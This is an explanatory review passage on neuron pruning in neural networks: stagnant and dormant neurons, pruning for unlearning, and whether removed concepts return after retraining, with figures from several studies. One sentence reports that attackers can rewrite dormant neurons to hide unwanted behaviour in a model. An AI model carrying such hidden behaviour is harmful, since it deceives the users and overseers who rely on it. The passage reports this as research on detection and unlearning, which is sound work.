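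Neurons can stop adapting without being dormant. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, describe neurons with large incoming weights and gradients that are very small in comparison. They compute

update activity = norm of the gradient for the incoming weights ÷ norm of those weights

A neuron counts as stagnant if its average update activity is below a quarter of its layer's average. Such a neuron may still fire often and contribute a lot. Stagnant neurons tended to stay stagnant, and resets designed for dormant neurons did not help. Replacing each stagnant neuron with three neurons restored some ability to learn without changing the output at the moment of replacement. The three were a frozen copy of the original, a new neuron that could learn, and a frozen neuron that initially cancelled the new one's output.

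*SingularClip* (2026) describes two further reasons why networks lose the ability to learn. An optimiser such as Adam may rely on running averages from an earlier task, and growing weights may make each update smaller relative to the weights. A network can therefore learn slowly without having many dormant neurons.

### Rewriting a neuron

Resets avoid the difficulty with clamping described in the previous section, because a developer who can edit the weights can replace neuron C's small outgoing weight instead of forcing C far above its usual activation. C contributes so little that replacing all its weights need not noticeably affect the network's current outputs, so a weakly connected neuron is easy to reuse for something else even though it is hard to use as it is.

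This also creates a security risk. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that attackers can rewrite dormant neurons to hide unwanted behaviour in a model, though inspecting the weights detected most of these edits.

### How a removed concept returns

Pruning can remove an ability that fine-tuning leaves in place, but further training may bring it back. Lo, Cohen and Barez tested this in three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, after fine-tuning them to label names in text. They ranked all the neurons by the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

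The table shows F1 scores for labelling all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
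| After 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained almost all of its performance in two passes through the retraining data. That data contained labelled place names, so the models may have learned the task again instead of recovering something that remained after pruning. The recovery was also not clearly faster than the original fine-tuning, which took only three passes.

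Random pruning did more damage to DistilGPT2 than removing its supposed place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues argue that random pruning slowed recovery because it did not target coherent concepts. A simpler explanation is that the ranking did not find the neurons DistilGPT2 most needed for the task. The paper does not report random pruning for DistilBERT, so that model's collapse could be partly due to losing half its neurons, whichever ones they were.

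After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were distributed differently across layers. DistilBERT's final layer contained 22.1% of them before pruning and 9.0% afterwards, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. Layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share also moved from the final layer to an earlier one, while in GPT-2 the distribution became more even.

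Part of this shift would have happened without any relearning. The final layer lost many of its highest-ranked neurons, so the remaining ones were those that had responded least to place names. The ranking is also relative, so some neurons will always be at the top, even if none responds strongly.

The change in responses is more directly visible in individual neurons. One neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 initially responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", two of which were in the original list. Lo and colleagues suggest that a concept tends to return in neurons that already responded to similar words, but say the exact relationship is unclear.

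### Removing an ability by pruning

Developers who prune for unlearning want to remove one ability and keep the others. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron by comparing its activity on two datasets:

score = average activation on text to forget ÷ (average activation on text to keep + ε)

The activations are absolute values, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 on other text scores almost 20. Unlike the dormancy score, this ratio barely changes when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled, because rescaling multiplies both averages by the same factor. It can also identify a specialised neuron that rarely fires, as long as the text to forget contains its trigger.

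Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of feed-forward neurons at a time, recalculating the scores after each step. In OPT-6.7B, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 35% while accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When they reduced accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code as a whole, which suggests that similar abilities share more neurons.

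Other abilities were easier to remove. In LLaMA 2 7B, pruning 0.5% of feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to 0.0%. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. In an image classifier with 100 classes, pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%.

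Pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from general text better than pruning attention neurons in OPT and Galactica, but the two methods worked about equally well in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout in the feed-forward layers makes neurons more specialised, since OPT and Galactica were trained with it and Pythia was not. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

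The study did not test how quickly retraining would restore the lost abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. If a model fails a task immediately after pruning, that is not enough to show that the behaviour has been removed.

### Skills that share neurons

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used an artificial task to test whether pruning leaves part of a skill behind. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. Some digits indicated which subtasks applied, and the network had to decide whether the digits belonging to those subtasks contained an odd or even number of ones. A combined task used three subtasks with nine digits in total.

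Researchers trained small networks on two combined tasks and their subtasks. They then pruned as many neurons as they could, starting with those that mattered least for the first combined task, while still being able to restore that task with 1,000 steps of retraining. A little training could often also restore some performance on the second combined task, which they had wanted to remove.

This is better evidence of leftover skills than the recovery in Lo and colleagues' models, because 1,000 steps are too few to learn a combined task from scratch. In a related experiment, none of 40 networks trained only on a 16-digit combined task learned it within 2 billion examples. However, the overlap between skills varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second task completely.

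Michaud and colleagues removed the second task more reliably by continuing training on the first with an extra penalty, called group lasso:

loss on the task to keep + λ × Σ ‖wₙ‖

Here wₙ contains all the incoming and outgoing weights and the bias of neuron n. The penalty pulls each neuron's weights towards zero with a force that stays constant as they shrink. Suppose a neuron receives no other gradient, wₙ has norm 1, λ is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent then reduces the norm by 0.0001 per step, so it reaches zero after 10,000 steps.

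The penalty therefore acts even on neurons that the training data never activates. After 10,000 training steps with the penalty, the researchers could not restore the second task at any level of pruning. The same penalty would presumably erase other rare skills missing from the data, including ones the developer wanted to keep.

Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons from the language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in predicting Python code, then retrained it on Python. After moderate retraining, the model performed about as well whether they had removed random neurons or those with the lowest estimated importance for Python. They found no clear division into Python and non-Python neurons, though they acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might find one.

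This is consistent with Pochinkov and Schoots' success in reducing a model's accuracy on code more than on general text. They compared neuron activity on both kinds of text and measured accuracy without retraining, whereas Michaud and colleagues scored neurons only on Python and retrained the model after pruning. Some neurons can matter more for code than for other text even if retraining can make up for their loss. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether their pruned language models had lost abilities outside Python.
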